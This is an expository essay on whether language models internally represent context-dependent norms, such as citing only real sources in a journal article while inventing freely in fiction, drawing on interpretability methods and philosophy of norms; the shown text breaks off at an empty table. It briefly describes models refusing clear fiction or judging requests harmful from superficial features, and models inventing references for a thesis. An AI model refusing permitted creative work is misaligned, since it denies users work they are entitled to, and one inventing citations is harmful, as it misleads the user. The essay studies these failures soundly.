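# Do language models represent the norms that tie writing style to context?

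## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The models' style changes with the occasion, so they write a contract differently from a bedtime story. A writer's obligations to the reader also change with the occasion. For example, a short story can cite invented works, but a journal article has to cite real ones. Language models often handle this difference correctly, and the question is what inside them enables them to do so.

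Two people might ask a language model for the same paragraph, a review of past research on whether street lighting makes city birds sing earlier in the morning. One wants it for a journal article. The other wants it for a short story, in which an ornithologist delivers it to a half-empty lecture hall.

The two answers can look much alike, since both can contain names, dates, findings and disagreements. But in a good answer to the first request, every name belongs to someone who published the cited work, and that work reported the findings attributed to it. Where the model has no reliable source, a good answer leaves a gap or notes that the source is missing. The ornithologist in the story can cite a man called Hollis who stood in a Leeds car park every dawn in 1974, and it does no harm that Hollis never existed. A real name might even be worse, since the story could attribute invented statements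 to a living researcher.

Hedging changes too. In the article, "may" and "suggests" show the reader how far the evidence goes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. Hedging every claim equally therefore defeats the purpose. The ornithologist's hedges are part of his character, so he hedges if he is cautious and speaks forcefully if he isn't.

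Both differences stem from who is claiming what. An article's author asserts its contents, but readers know that a story's author isn't asserting what the ornithologist tells his audience. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it wrote for its model Claude. The honesty norms there apply to sincere assertions but not to "performative" ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views.

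### Three explanations

A model that handles both requests well may only be reacting to their wording. Phrases like "journal article" and "earlier research" tend to occur near surnames, years in brackets and cautious verbs, so a model that has learned these associations will produce those features in response. It will likewise respond to "short story" with dialogue and descriptions of weather. A surface cue is a feature of a prompt's wording or format that can vary while the situation stays the same. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) illustrates how small such a cue can be. In one version of a test sentence, a waitress politely takes the customer's orders, and in the other she "must" politely take them, though her job is the same in both.

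Alternatively, the model may have a context label, which is an internal state that represents the kind of text or situation. For a research article, this state would be the same whichever words indicated the kind of text, and it would lead the model to follow the habits typical of research articles. In that case, nothing in the model would represent the rule that a citation must refer to a real work.

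The remaining possibility is that the model represents what the context requires. A norm is a standard that makes some behaviour required, permitted or forbidden in a context. On this explanation, the model has an internal state, called a norm representation, that encodes the norm itself (sources cited in the article must exist, but those cited in the story need not), and what the model writes depends on that state.

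These explanations can be true together. A model's only input is the prompt, so even a representation of a norm has to depend on cues in the wording. Each explanation can also be partly true. A model might represent a requirement about citations but have only habits about hedging. Or it might represent the citation requirement weakly, so that the requirement determines the output when the wording is neutral but is overridden when the wording strongly favors a different style. Deciding when an internal state counts as a representation of a norm takes stricter criteria than these sketches supply.

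For most requests the answer makes no practical difference, because the wording, the kind of text and the requirement all point the same way. It matters when they conflict. Suppose a student asks, in the tone of a text message, for "a quick para on the bird stuff" for her thesis. The wording is casual, but the paragraph must meet scholarly standards, and a model that reacts only to wording could give her invented references. If a novelist asks for a fictional ornithologist's lecture in stiff academic prose with footnotes, the same model might balk at inventing anything or add a warning that he should check the sources. Anthropic's list of things it does not want from Claude includes errors of this second kind, such as refusing to engage with clear fiction and judging a request harmful from "superficial features".

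A model with good context labels would handle both of these people but could still go wrong elsewhere. Many historical novels, for example, end with an afterword explaining which events really happened. The afterword is part of a work of fiction and is often written in the same voice, but its claims have to be true.

### How a language model produces text

In ordinary cases, all three explanations predict the same good paragraph, so researchers study the computation that produces it as well as the output.

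A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. The caution of the journal article therefore consists of a higher probability of "may" or "suggests" at certain points, and the three explanations are competing accounts of what raised it.

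Between the prompt and those probabilities lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, describe the update at layer ℓ in a form that simplifies to:

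h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h is the running vector at one position in the text, called the residual stream. The attention part brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the information at each position. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

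By the time the model writes a citation, the words "short story" may be hundreds of tokens back, but attention can carry information from them to the current position. The three explanations differ on whether that information is little more than a trace of the words, a label for the kind of text, or a signal that invention is allowed.

The numbers in all these matrices come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Barez and colleagues report that models fairly consistently learn simple statistics of the data, such as which tokens tend to follow which, before complex ones, and form internal features for surface patterns before features for abstract meaning. Reactions to wording are therefore probably among the first things a model learns, and they may well survive later training. Pretraining text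 also gives the model little evidence for distinguishing what is usual from what is required. For example, published articles are supposed to cite real works and mostly do, so the text rarely shows this norm being broken.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers do this with human ratings of answers and, increasingly, with written standards too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as crucial to Anthropic's training process and as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. Norms stated in plain words can therefore affect what the model learns. This doesn't establish that the model represents those norms, because good enough habits would produce the right behaviour in every case the training covered.

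### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To look for the difference between article and story, they could run a model on a few hundred requests of each kind, save the activation h at some layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that W·h + b separates the two groups. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. After some processing of the activations, the classifier distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy.

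Such a result shows that the information is present in a form that a simple probe can read, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may not use the information, and the probe may have found something that merely accompanies the property. For example, requests for articles and stories differ in vocabulary, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting a trace of the word "journal". Researchers can guard against one kind of false success by training the same probe on random labels. If it does about as well on those, its accuracy reflects the power of the probe more than the contents of the model. Random labels don't solve the "journal" problem, which requires prompts that keep the vocabulary the same.

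*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the same internal features twice, once by how heavily a probe relied on them and once by how strongly small changes to them would shift the model's own output between "True" and "False". The two rankings could differ substantially, although some features influenced both the probe and the model.

Steering intervenes where a probe only reads. The usual recipe takes the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracts the average on another:

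v = mean(h on story requests) − mean(h on article requests)

Researchers add αv to the residual stream while the model answers a new request, where the number α sets the strength. If a model that has received the article request then starts inventing ornithologists, the direction v has a causal influence on invention. Barez and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Steering cannot by itself show what the direction represents or how it produces the effect. The vector v contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences in wording, and adding it can change several features at once or make the model use a computational path it would never use otherwise. A direction that works for one task or model may also fail on another.

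With activation patching, researchers move an activation from one run of the model into another. They run the story request and save, say, the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the prompt. Then they run the article request, put the saved activation in the place of the original one, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. The measure of the effect is a difference:

s = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

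M can be any number computed from the output, such as the score of a real author's surname minus the score of a made-up one. A large s shows that the model's computation at that place affects M for those prompts. It doesn't show what the activation contains, because the swap carries over the wording of the story request along with any label or norm. A small s doesn't rule out that the model uses the swapped information, because models often hold the same information in several places, and the unswapped copies can keep M from changing much.

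Steering and patching usually act on whole activations, which mix many things. Single neurons are of limited use as a smaller unit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) notes. To find better units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. They don't have to choose a property to look for in advance, as they would with a probe, so the method can turn up candidates that no one had thought of. It doesn't prove that a feature is a unit in which the model computes, or that the model uses it, even when the feature is easy to name.

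Two papers give reasons to take that limit seriously. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines with frozen random parts matched fully trained autoencoders on tests of reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing, so passing those tests proves less than researchers had hoped. A dictionary can also split a general category into narrower features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder that may end up with separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, a dictionary could contain features for footnotes, brackets and "et al." but none for the requirement that sources exist, and those features would not show whether the model represents that requirement.

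A feature's name can mislead in the other direction too. An exploratory part of *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) varied the prompt for features that had looked moral. The features kept about four fifths of their activity when "ethically" replaced "morally" at the end of the prompt. They hardly responded when the prompt opened with "Morally speaking" and ended on a neutral word, although the question was still moral. The features responded to a moral word at the position where the researchers measured them. A feature named "sources must be real" would need the same check, with the word "sources" moved or removed.

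## What a norm is, and how it differs from a style, a genre and an instruction

Anyone looking for requirements inside a model needs to know how they differ from everything else that makes an article look like an article. Setman and Kelly (2020) point out that norms, in the sense of what is required, permitted or forbidden, can guide behaviour even if nobody has written them down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, some scholars instead identify norms with recurrent behaviour that an observer could record, and others look only at beliefs and expectations.

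A norm is more than recurrent behaviour, because behaviour can be common and still breach a norm. If half of all authors padded their reference lists with works they had never opened, padding would still be wrong. If a norm were only recurrent behaviour, a model that reproduced the behaviour would have captured the whole norm, and it would hardly matter which of the three explanations was true.

### Register, genre and style

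In the linguistics textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad classify the features of texts by why they occur. A register is the variety of language that goes with a situation of use, and its typical features serve a purpose in that situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because the speakers are addressing each other, while a news report has few of these because its writer isn't addressing a particular reader. Registers differ in how often features occur. For example, conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns.

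A genre, in their terms, is a kind of text with a conventional structure. A genre feature may occur only once in a text, often at the beginning or end, like the greeting in a letter. Style covers the features that an author or the writers of a period prefer for aesthetic reasons.

None of these definitions includes a claim about how people ought to write, but a feature of a register or genre can also fall under a norm. The table adds instructions and mere regularities, with an example of each from both kinds of writing.

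| | In a research article | In a short story | What a departure amounts to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regularity | Titles often contain a colon | Titles are often short | Something unusual |
| Register | Frequent "may" and "suggests" | Frequent past-tense verbs and dialogue | Language that suits its purpose less well |
| Genre | An abstract at the front, references at the back | "Once upon a time" | A text that looks malformed, or like another kind of text |
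| Style | A liking for short sentences | Dialogue without quotation marks | A difference of taste |
| Instruction | "Keep it under forty references" | "Set it in Leeds" | One person's unmet request |
| Norm | Cited works must exist and must contain what the author attributes to them | The author may invent sources, but may not pass the story off as a report | Grounds for others to object |

Biber and Conrad also hold that the situation is more basic than the language. People use questions and pronouns because they are talking to someone. A language model, however, has access to the situation only through language, so it has to infer from the words what circumstances would have produced them.

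A norm differs from an instruction in scope and source. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) imagine Alice with an apple and a banana in front of her. She might remember that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, or that eating apples is forbidden. Either memory makes her more likely to take the banana. But Bob's request concerns this apple on this occasion, while the prohibition would come to mind in many situations involving apples.

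An instruction such as "This is for a short story" can change which norms apply. But an instruction can't always cancel a norm. If a student tells a model to make up the references for her thesis, her examiners' standards don't change.

### What people expect of one another

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains a norm's hold on people by their expectations of each other. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, restate the account. A person prefers to conform to a social norm on condition that she believes

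- others will follow it (an empirical expectation), and
- others think that people ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

In *Habits of the Mind*, a chapter of the same book, Bicchieri (2012) adds that a norm survives only if enough people have such beliefs and preferences.

Checking references can be a norm. It takes an author an afternoon, and she would benefit if everyone else checked theirs while she skipped hers. If she believes that her colleagues check and expect her to do the same, she would rather check too. If she comes to think that nobody else does, she no longer has a reason to. The colon in her title is different because, although she may use one because other people do, she doesn't think anyone would hold its absence against her. The review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives gossip and exclusion from later exchanges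 as examples of what people may expect when they break a rule about sharing.

The account also suggests where a model could find evidence of an "ought" that published articles rarely supply. People express normative expectations in referees' reports, retraction notices, marking guides and hostile reviews. These texts are a small share of what people write, and only experiments can show whether a model learns the "ought" from them.

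### The citation norm

Citation practices vary a great deal between fields. Hyland (1999), in *Academic attribution*, studied 80 research articles from eight disciplines and interviewed experienced writers. Macmillan's *Differences across Disciplines*, a teaching page, reproduces his counts, which total 5,372 citations.

| Discipline | Citations per article | Citations per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
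| Sociology | 104.0 | 12.5 |
| Marketing | 94.9 | 10.1 |
| Philosophy | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| Biology | 82.7 | 15.5 |
| Applied linguistics | 75.3 | 10.8 |
| Electronic engineering | 42.8 | 8.4 |
| Mechanical engineering | 27.5 | 7.3 |
| Physics | 24.8 | 7.4 |

The sociologists cited about four times as often per article as the physicists, but much of that gap is due to article length. Dividing citations per article by citations per thousand words gives a length of roughly 8,300 words for sociology articles and 3,400 for physics articles. Per thousand words, the sociologists cited only 1.7 times as often as the physicists, and biology rises from fourth to first in citation frequency.

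These numbers describe what is usual, so a physicist with forty references is well above the average but has done nothing wrong. Authors must meet at least two requirements when they cite. The first is to credit the work they rely on. How many references this takes depends on the field, since a claim that needs a source in sociology may have a counterpart in physics that every reader already accepts. The second is to cite works that exist and that contain what the author attributes to them. Hyland's counts can't show whether this second requirement varies by field, because they would include invented references along with real ones. For the same reason, a model could match the sociology row even if all its citations were false.

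A later study by Hyland and Jiang, *Points of reference*, shows how a regularity and a requirement can grow together. It compares 2.2 million words of articles from the same leading journals in four disciplines in 1965, 1985 and 2015, and finds a substantial rise in citations. Citations rose partly because there is more research to cite and electronic access makes it easier to find. The study also concludes that citation is "increasingly required" to embed new research in what a discipline already knows. Counting citations alone can't separate these causes.

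Citations also signal that a text is academic, and Swales (2014) calls them the most obvious indication of this. They are therefore a surface cue and a mark of genre as well as something a norm governs, which makes them awkward to study. A model might produce citations because they make a paragraph look scholarly, and a fiction writer can use them for the same reason.

### Fiction has a norm too

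A story's freedom to invent can look like nothing more than the absence of the citation norm. The classic argument against this comes from a philosopher of language, Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*. He compares a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a young officer potters in a garden near Dublin in 1916. Both writers use words literally. But Shanahan is making assertions, and Searle lists the rules that bind anyone who does so:

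- She commits herself to the truth of what she asserts.
- She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not be obviously true to both her and her reader already.
- She commits herself to believing it.

If she breaks one of these rules, readers can call her report false, unfounded, pointless or a lie. None of the rules binds Murdoch. On Searle's account she is pretending to make assertions, as people pretend in charades, with no intention to deceive. When a story has a first-person narrator, the author often pretends to be somebody else making the assertions. The ornithologist's lecture fits this account, since its author is pretending to be a man telling an audience about Hollis in the car park.

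Searle pictures the rules of assertion as vertical lines that connect words to the world. Fiction adds horizontal conventions that cut those connections without changing what the words mean. Lying, by contrast, he says, needs no extra convention, because the rule against lying already defines what counts as breaking it. Someone who knew the rules of assertion but had never learned the conventions of fiction would mistake every novel for lies.

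So fiction takes more knowledge than assertion does. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright drew a related distinction between weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, and strong permission, where a norm explicitly allows it, as it allows invention in fiction. A model that invents freely in short stories may be using this strong permission, or it may not have learned the citation norm at all, in which case it will invent in journal articles too.

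The permission also has limits. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake if Dr Watson never lived, but he did if Holmes and Watson go from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route. A realistic novel carries more of these commitments than a fairy tale, and how many depends on what the author has led readers to expect. The ornithologist can cite a Hollis who never lived, but in a realistic story he can't report hummingbirds nesting wild in Leeds unless the author wants readers to doubt him.

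García-Carpintero rejects the pretence theory. He holds that making fiction is its own kind of speech act, and that writers can also use fiction to make real assertions indirectly, much as a speaker can hint. Searle had rejected the idea of a special fictional act. He argued that the act a sentence performs depends on its meaning, so if there were such an act, every sentence in a novel would need an additional, fictional meaning, and readers would have to learn the language again. On both views, making fiction differs from sincere assertion, and competent readers recognise the difference.

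Searle also concludes that the author's intention makes a text fiction, and that no property of the wording does. A paragraph on dawn song could therefore be identical, word for word, in the journal and in the story, and the relevant difference would then lie outside the paragraph. Searle's claim is about what makes a text fiction, so readers can still recognize fiction from evidence such as a title page or a familiar opening. A model that reacts to wording could also tell the two apart, because it has the rest of the prompt.

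### Rules that developers have written for models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down norms of this kind. The exemption for performative assertions in Anthropic's constitution covers brainstorming, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up. This is close to Searle's distinction, except that his depends on the author's intention and Anthropic's on what both parties understand. Under the 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model should not by default mislead the user, whether by making false statements or by leaving out something important, but the user can lift that default with an explicit instruction. Anthropic's exception is therefore based on the kind of speech, and OpenAI's on the user's permission. Both exceptions cover an ordinary short story.

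When a model ghostwrites part of a student's thesis, the student is the one who will assert it, so a rule about the model's own sincere assertions doesn't obviously apply to the draft. The rule against misleading the user does apply, because a model that includes an invented reference without comment leads her to believe the reference is real.

Documents like these start out closer to instructions than to social norms, because a single company writes them for its own models. In this case they also record an existing expectation, since readers wanted real references in journal articles long before language models existed.

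### Conforming to a rule and following it

A model's answers can satisfy all these rules even if the rules play no part in producing them. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Wilfrid Sellars distinguished merely conforming to a rule from obeying it, which means acting with the rule in mind. He argued that people can't learn a language only by obeying its rules, because a beginner would have to understand the rules first, which would take another language with rules of its own, and so on without end.

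Sellars proposed a category in between, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. Each turn in a bee's dance occurs because of its place in the whole dance, since natural selection favoured bees that danced that way, but the bee doesn't intend to follow a pattern. Sellars thought children learn their first moves in language in a similar way, from adults who do know the rules.

Post-training is similar. If trainers who know the citation norm reward answers that follow it, the norm explains the model's resulting habit through its effect on the trainers, even if no state in the model encodes the norm.

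Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a harder problem. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now somebody asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that she had always meant addition by "plus" and not another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57; otherwise 5

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Kripke argues that her dispositions to answer can't settle which one she means. They are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and in any case they determine what she will answer, not what she ought to answer. The solution he finds in Wittgenstein relies on other people, who accept or correct her answers, rather than on any fact about her alone.

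A rule about citations can have a quus-like rival:

- Rule A: in academic writing, cite only real works.
- Rule B: in academic writing, cite only real works, unless the request reads like a text message.

If training contained no academic requests in the tone of a text message, a perfect record in training would be consistent with both rules. The rules give different results for the student's request for "a quick para on the bird stuff", just as addition and Kripke's "quaddition" give different results for 68 and 57.

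Looking inside the model doesn't solve Kripke's problem, because the mechanism there is finite too. It can also break down, and calling an output a breakdown already assumes which rule the mechanism was carrying out. But researchers only need to exclude particular rival rules that would do damage, not prove that one rule fits every conceivable request. A well-chosen request can separate rule A from rule B. The sceptic's argument still limits what researchers can conclude, because evidence that excludes rule B leaves open every rival that nobody has thought to test.

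### If people are completing patterns too

Leibo and colleagues challenge the whole contrast with a theory of human behaviour. They treat each person as having something like a language model in the brain, and explain behaviour as predictive pattern completion. A person facing a choice in effect answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Leibo and colleagues mean this as a description of how the brain organises the information, not as a claim that people literally talk to themselves this way.

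In their theory, behaviour is normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Norms can be explicit or implicit. People can state explicit norms, such as laws, in words. They recall such a norm from memory and it shapes what they do next, much as text in a prompt shapes a model's continuation. Implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, are stored in the network's weights through repetition. People follow and enforce them without being able to say exactly what they are. With enough practice, an explicit norm can become implicit, and when the two conflict, people tend to follow the implicit one.

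Leibo and colleagues support this mostly by reinterpreting existing research, such as the finding that a distracting memory task disrupts deliberate judgments but leaves habitual ones intact. They argue that their theory explains as much as rational choice theories and is simpler because it needs no built-in rewards or preferences. But the theory starts with a person who has already absorbed a culture, and they acknowledge that it explains less about where culture first came from. It also isn't direct evidence about the contents of any language model, because it uses models to explain people.

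If they are right anyway, a researcher who finds no state in a model that spells out the citation rule has not found a difference between the model and a scholar. The answer to "What kind of situation is this?" is a context label, and in their account the behaviour can follow from that label without any step that states a requirement. A careful scholar may always have followed the citation rule this way. The theory also gives a reason to interpret activations carefully. If the norm is in the weights, the activations for any one request might show only its effects.

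But the theory keeps the difference between what is usual and what is required, and it defines each by what would change behaviour. People are sensitive to convention if replacing some of the precedents they remember makes them likelier to act in the new way, and likelier still as the replaced share grows. A sanction works differently. In a context c, let a′ be inventing a reference and a leaving a gap. Some piece of social information s, such as news that a journal has retracted an article over invented references, is a sanction against a′ if it reverses which of them is more probable:

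p(a′) > p(a) in c, but p(a′) < p(a) once s is part of c

A system that tracked only how often people invent references would have no reason to respond to people's disapproval itself. So although people and language models both complete patterns, we can still ask whether a given completion depends on the wording, the kind of text, or what people in that setting demand and object to.

### Texts that mix kinds

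Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* (1962) consists of a 999-line poem by an invented poet, John Shade, with a foreword, commentary and index by an invented scholar, Charles Kinbote. The whole book could be labelled "novel" and most of its pages "scholarly commentary", but neither label gives the right norms. Nabokov may invent whatever he likes, while Kinbote, within the story, has a scholar's obligations and fails them badly. In one note he presents two lines from a draft as Shade's, and hundreds of lines later he admits that they are tainted by "wistful thinking". Readers get the joke only if they know what an editor owes an author. A model that had learned only the habits of commentary could imitate Kinbote's format, but to make him go wrong in the right places it would need some grasp of the standard he is breaking.

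Parody papers can share a form but fall under different norms. In 1948 Isaac Asimov published a mock chemistry paper, with invented references, about a substance that dissolves just before anyone adds water. It appeared in a science fiction magazine whose readers could tell it was a parody, so the false references broke no norm. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a nonsensical article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, whose editors took it as sincere. Sokal said afterwards that its references and quotations were genuine, so he kept the citation norm but broke the norm of sincerity. Both texts are parodies of a research article, but a reader couldn't infer from that description whether the references were real or whether anyone had a right to complain.

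The afterword of a historical novel seems easier. Searle points out that a work of fiction can contain nonfictional discourse, and he takes the remark about happy families that opens *Anna Karenina* to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. On his account, a sincere afterword is also genuine assertion, at greater length. But a passage's position at the back of the book doesn't show whether it is sincere. Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* ends with "Historical Notes", the transcript of an academic conference in 2195, and every scholar in it is invented.

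Someone who thinks models have only context labels can explain all of these cases with finer labels, such as "sincere afterword", "mock afterword" and "unreliable commentary". Linguistics permits this, since Biber and Conrad allow registers at any level of detail, down to the methods sections of experimental medical articles. But the explanation gets weaker as the labels multiply, because a label that changed when, and only when, the requirement changed would be hard to distinguish from a representation of the norm. To separate the two, a researcher would need the requirement to change while the kind of text stayed the same, for example if a journal told contributors that they could make up their sources for one April issue.

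## What would make an internal state a representation of a norm

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the uses of the word "representation" in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels of strictness. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. A stricter sense adds that the information must bear on the system's goals, or have a format that other parts of the system could readily use. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the information. A rat's brain might carry clear information about the texture of a maze's walls without that information affecting its search for food.

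The loosest sense of representation, carrying information, is too loose here, because any activation that differs between requests for articles and for stories carries information about the citation requirement, even if it only responds to the word "journal". Baker and colleagues point out two further problems with this sense. First, it gives a state no single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. Second, it doesn't allow a state to be wrong. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is, but its states carry as much information as anyone else's.

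### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into conditions that experimenters can check. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if

- it carries information about the property,
- the model uses that information to perform its task, and
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

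Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and expects the evidence for each to come in degrees.

A successful probe is enough for the information condition. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers reduce the information about the property in an activation while keeping information about other properties roughly unchanged. If the model uses it, the output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is", and researchers remove the information that the subject is singular. If the model then splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are", it was using that information. If it switches to "was", the intervention has affected something else. By the same standard, removing information about the citation requirement should make invented references more likely in an article without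 making the article chatty.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. Suppose BERT, retrained to judge grammar, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that an internal state wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. She can test this by changing only that state, so that it marks the word as a noun, and seeing whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

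That test could also separate two reasons why a model might put an invented reference in the student's thesis. Her casual message may have led to an internal state that encodes invention as permitted, in which case correcting the state should produce a real reference or a gap. Or the state may already encode invention as forbidden, but nothing later in the computation uses it, in which case the same intervention would make no difference. Only the first case is a misrepresentation of the norm.

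### From beliefs to norms

Harding's examples mostly concern grammar. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses something closer to a norm, an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. The paper proposes that such a state counts as belief-like to the extent that it shows accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

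A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, but a norm still holds when someone breaks it. If an author invents a reference, for example, the mistake is in the article. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives conditions much like Harding's but limits them to states that are meant to fit the world, leaving aside states, like norms, that the world is meant to fit.

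To represent a norm, an internal state has to both describe a fact and guide the model's conduct. For example, journals require real sources, and a model can be right or wrong about that. But a model could also encode this fact with no effect on its own conduct, the way an anthropologist can know the taboos of a village she is visiting without following them. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions therefore carry over to norms, with changes.

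**Accuracy.** For beliefs, the values that a probe reads from the state should match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For norms, they should match what the relevant community demands. Some test cases must come from areas where those demands differ from what members usually do, such as a field in which many authors pad their reference lists. Herrmann and Levinstein show how narrow test cases can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On a set of common facts, the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had found some property that coincided with truth in the original data. Most published writing does what is required, so a probe for norms could easily make the same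 kind of error and detect what is usual instead.

**Coherence.** Beliefs should be roughly consistent with each other, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change them. Norms have a similar logic. If inventing sources is forbidden, then authors are required not to invent them, so a state that encodes one should encode the other. Researchers can test for consistency without knowing the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way, which must be even or odd, though nobody knows which. Similarly, researchers can check whether a model's answers about an obscure journal's rules contradict each other without knowing the rules. But the condition has to be looser for norms because, unlike true sentences, norms in force can conflict. A researcher may owe her readers the name of a source and also owe the source anonymity, so some inconsistency in the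 state may be accurate.

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's **uniformity** condition, a model should encode truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities or numbers. They acknowledge some weak evidence that models don't do this, since Marks and Tegmark found different directions for truth in positive and negative sentences about cities. The condition should be narrower for norms, because "cite only real works" and "keep a patient's secrets" are separate requirements, and there is no reason to expect a model to encode them together. It's fairer to ask that a model encode the same requirement in the same way wherever it applies, for instance in articles, theses and sincere afterwords.

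**Use.** A model should use a belief as a belief when it produces output. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on what else is happening in the model. For example, a model can use a true belief to answer honestly or to deceive. A norm is easier to test in one respect, because it specifies the behaviour it governs. Changing the state from "forbidden" to "permitted" should make the model invent more. But changing a state that merely triggers a habit would have the same effect. If the model uses the state as a requirement, changing it should also affect how the model reviews someone else's manuscript or answers whether an author may make up a source.

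A model can use a representation of a norm without complying with the norm. Yetman gives the example of someone who orients a map of Toronto the wrong way round and so reliably gets lost, but still has a map. Yetman therefore requires a representation to support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, but doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. A model writing as a bad scholar like Kinbote could likewise use a representation of scholarly norms while breaking them.

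### The three explanations stated exactly

Let x be a prompt, and let B(x) be some feature of the output that a norm governs, such as the probability that the model invents a source. The explanations differ over which information in x determines B:

- Wording: B(x) = f(s(x)), where s(x) is a list of surface cues such as vocabulary, tone and format.
- Context label: B(x) = g(c(x)), where c(x) is the kind of text or situation, and g assigns a habit to each kind.
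- Norm: B(x) = h(n(c(x))), where n maps a context to what is required, permitted and forbidden there, and h turns the result into behaviour.

The function s has to leave out some of the prompt. If s(x) were the entire prompt, the wording explanation would fit every possible model, because the prompt is the only input that varies. So anyone who favours this explanation has to say which cues s includes.

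Now suppose that the wording changes while the context stays the same. The student words her request for a thesis paragraph once like a text message and once in formal prose. The cues differ, so f can give a different rate of invention for each request. Since c(x) is the same for both, neither g(c(x)) nor h(n(c(x))) can change.

It is harder to change the context and keep the wording, but two requests can use exactly the same words:

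- "My journal article is finished. Write the paragraph for my short story."
- "My short story is finished. Write the paragraph for my journal article."

If s records only tone and which words occur, it has the same value for both requests, and the wording explanation predicts the same rate of invention. The other two explanations predict more invention for the story. A cue such as "the kind of text named last" could also distinguish the requests, but reversing the order of the sentences would show whether such a cue was responsible.

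If the norm explanation is right, the rate of invention should be the same for an article and a thesis, because they are different contexts with the same requirement and n gives them the same value. The label explanation allows a different habit for each, so the rates could differ.

Finally, the rule can change while the context stays the same. Suppose a prompt asks for an article for a journal's April issue and mentions that the editors voted for a proposal to allow invented sources in it. In a second version, the editors voted against the proposal. The kind of text is the same in both, so g(c(x)) can't change, but the norm explanation predicts more invented sources in the first version. The function n then needs a second input, the rule r currently in force, and becomes n(c(x), r).

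| | Wording changes, context stays | Context changes, wording stays | Rule changes, context stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
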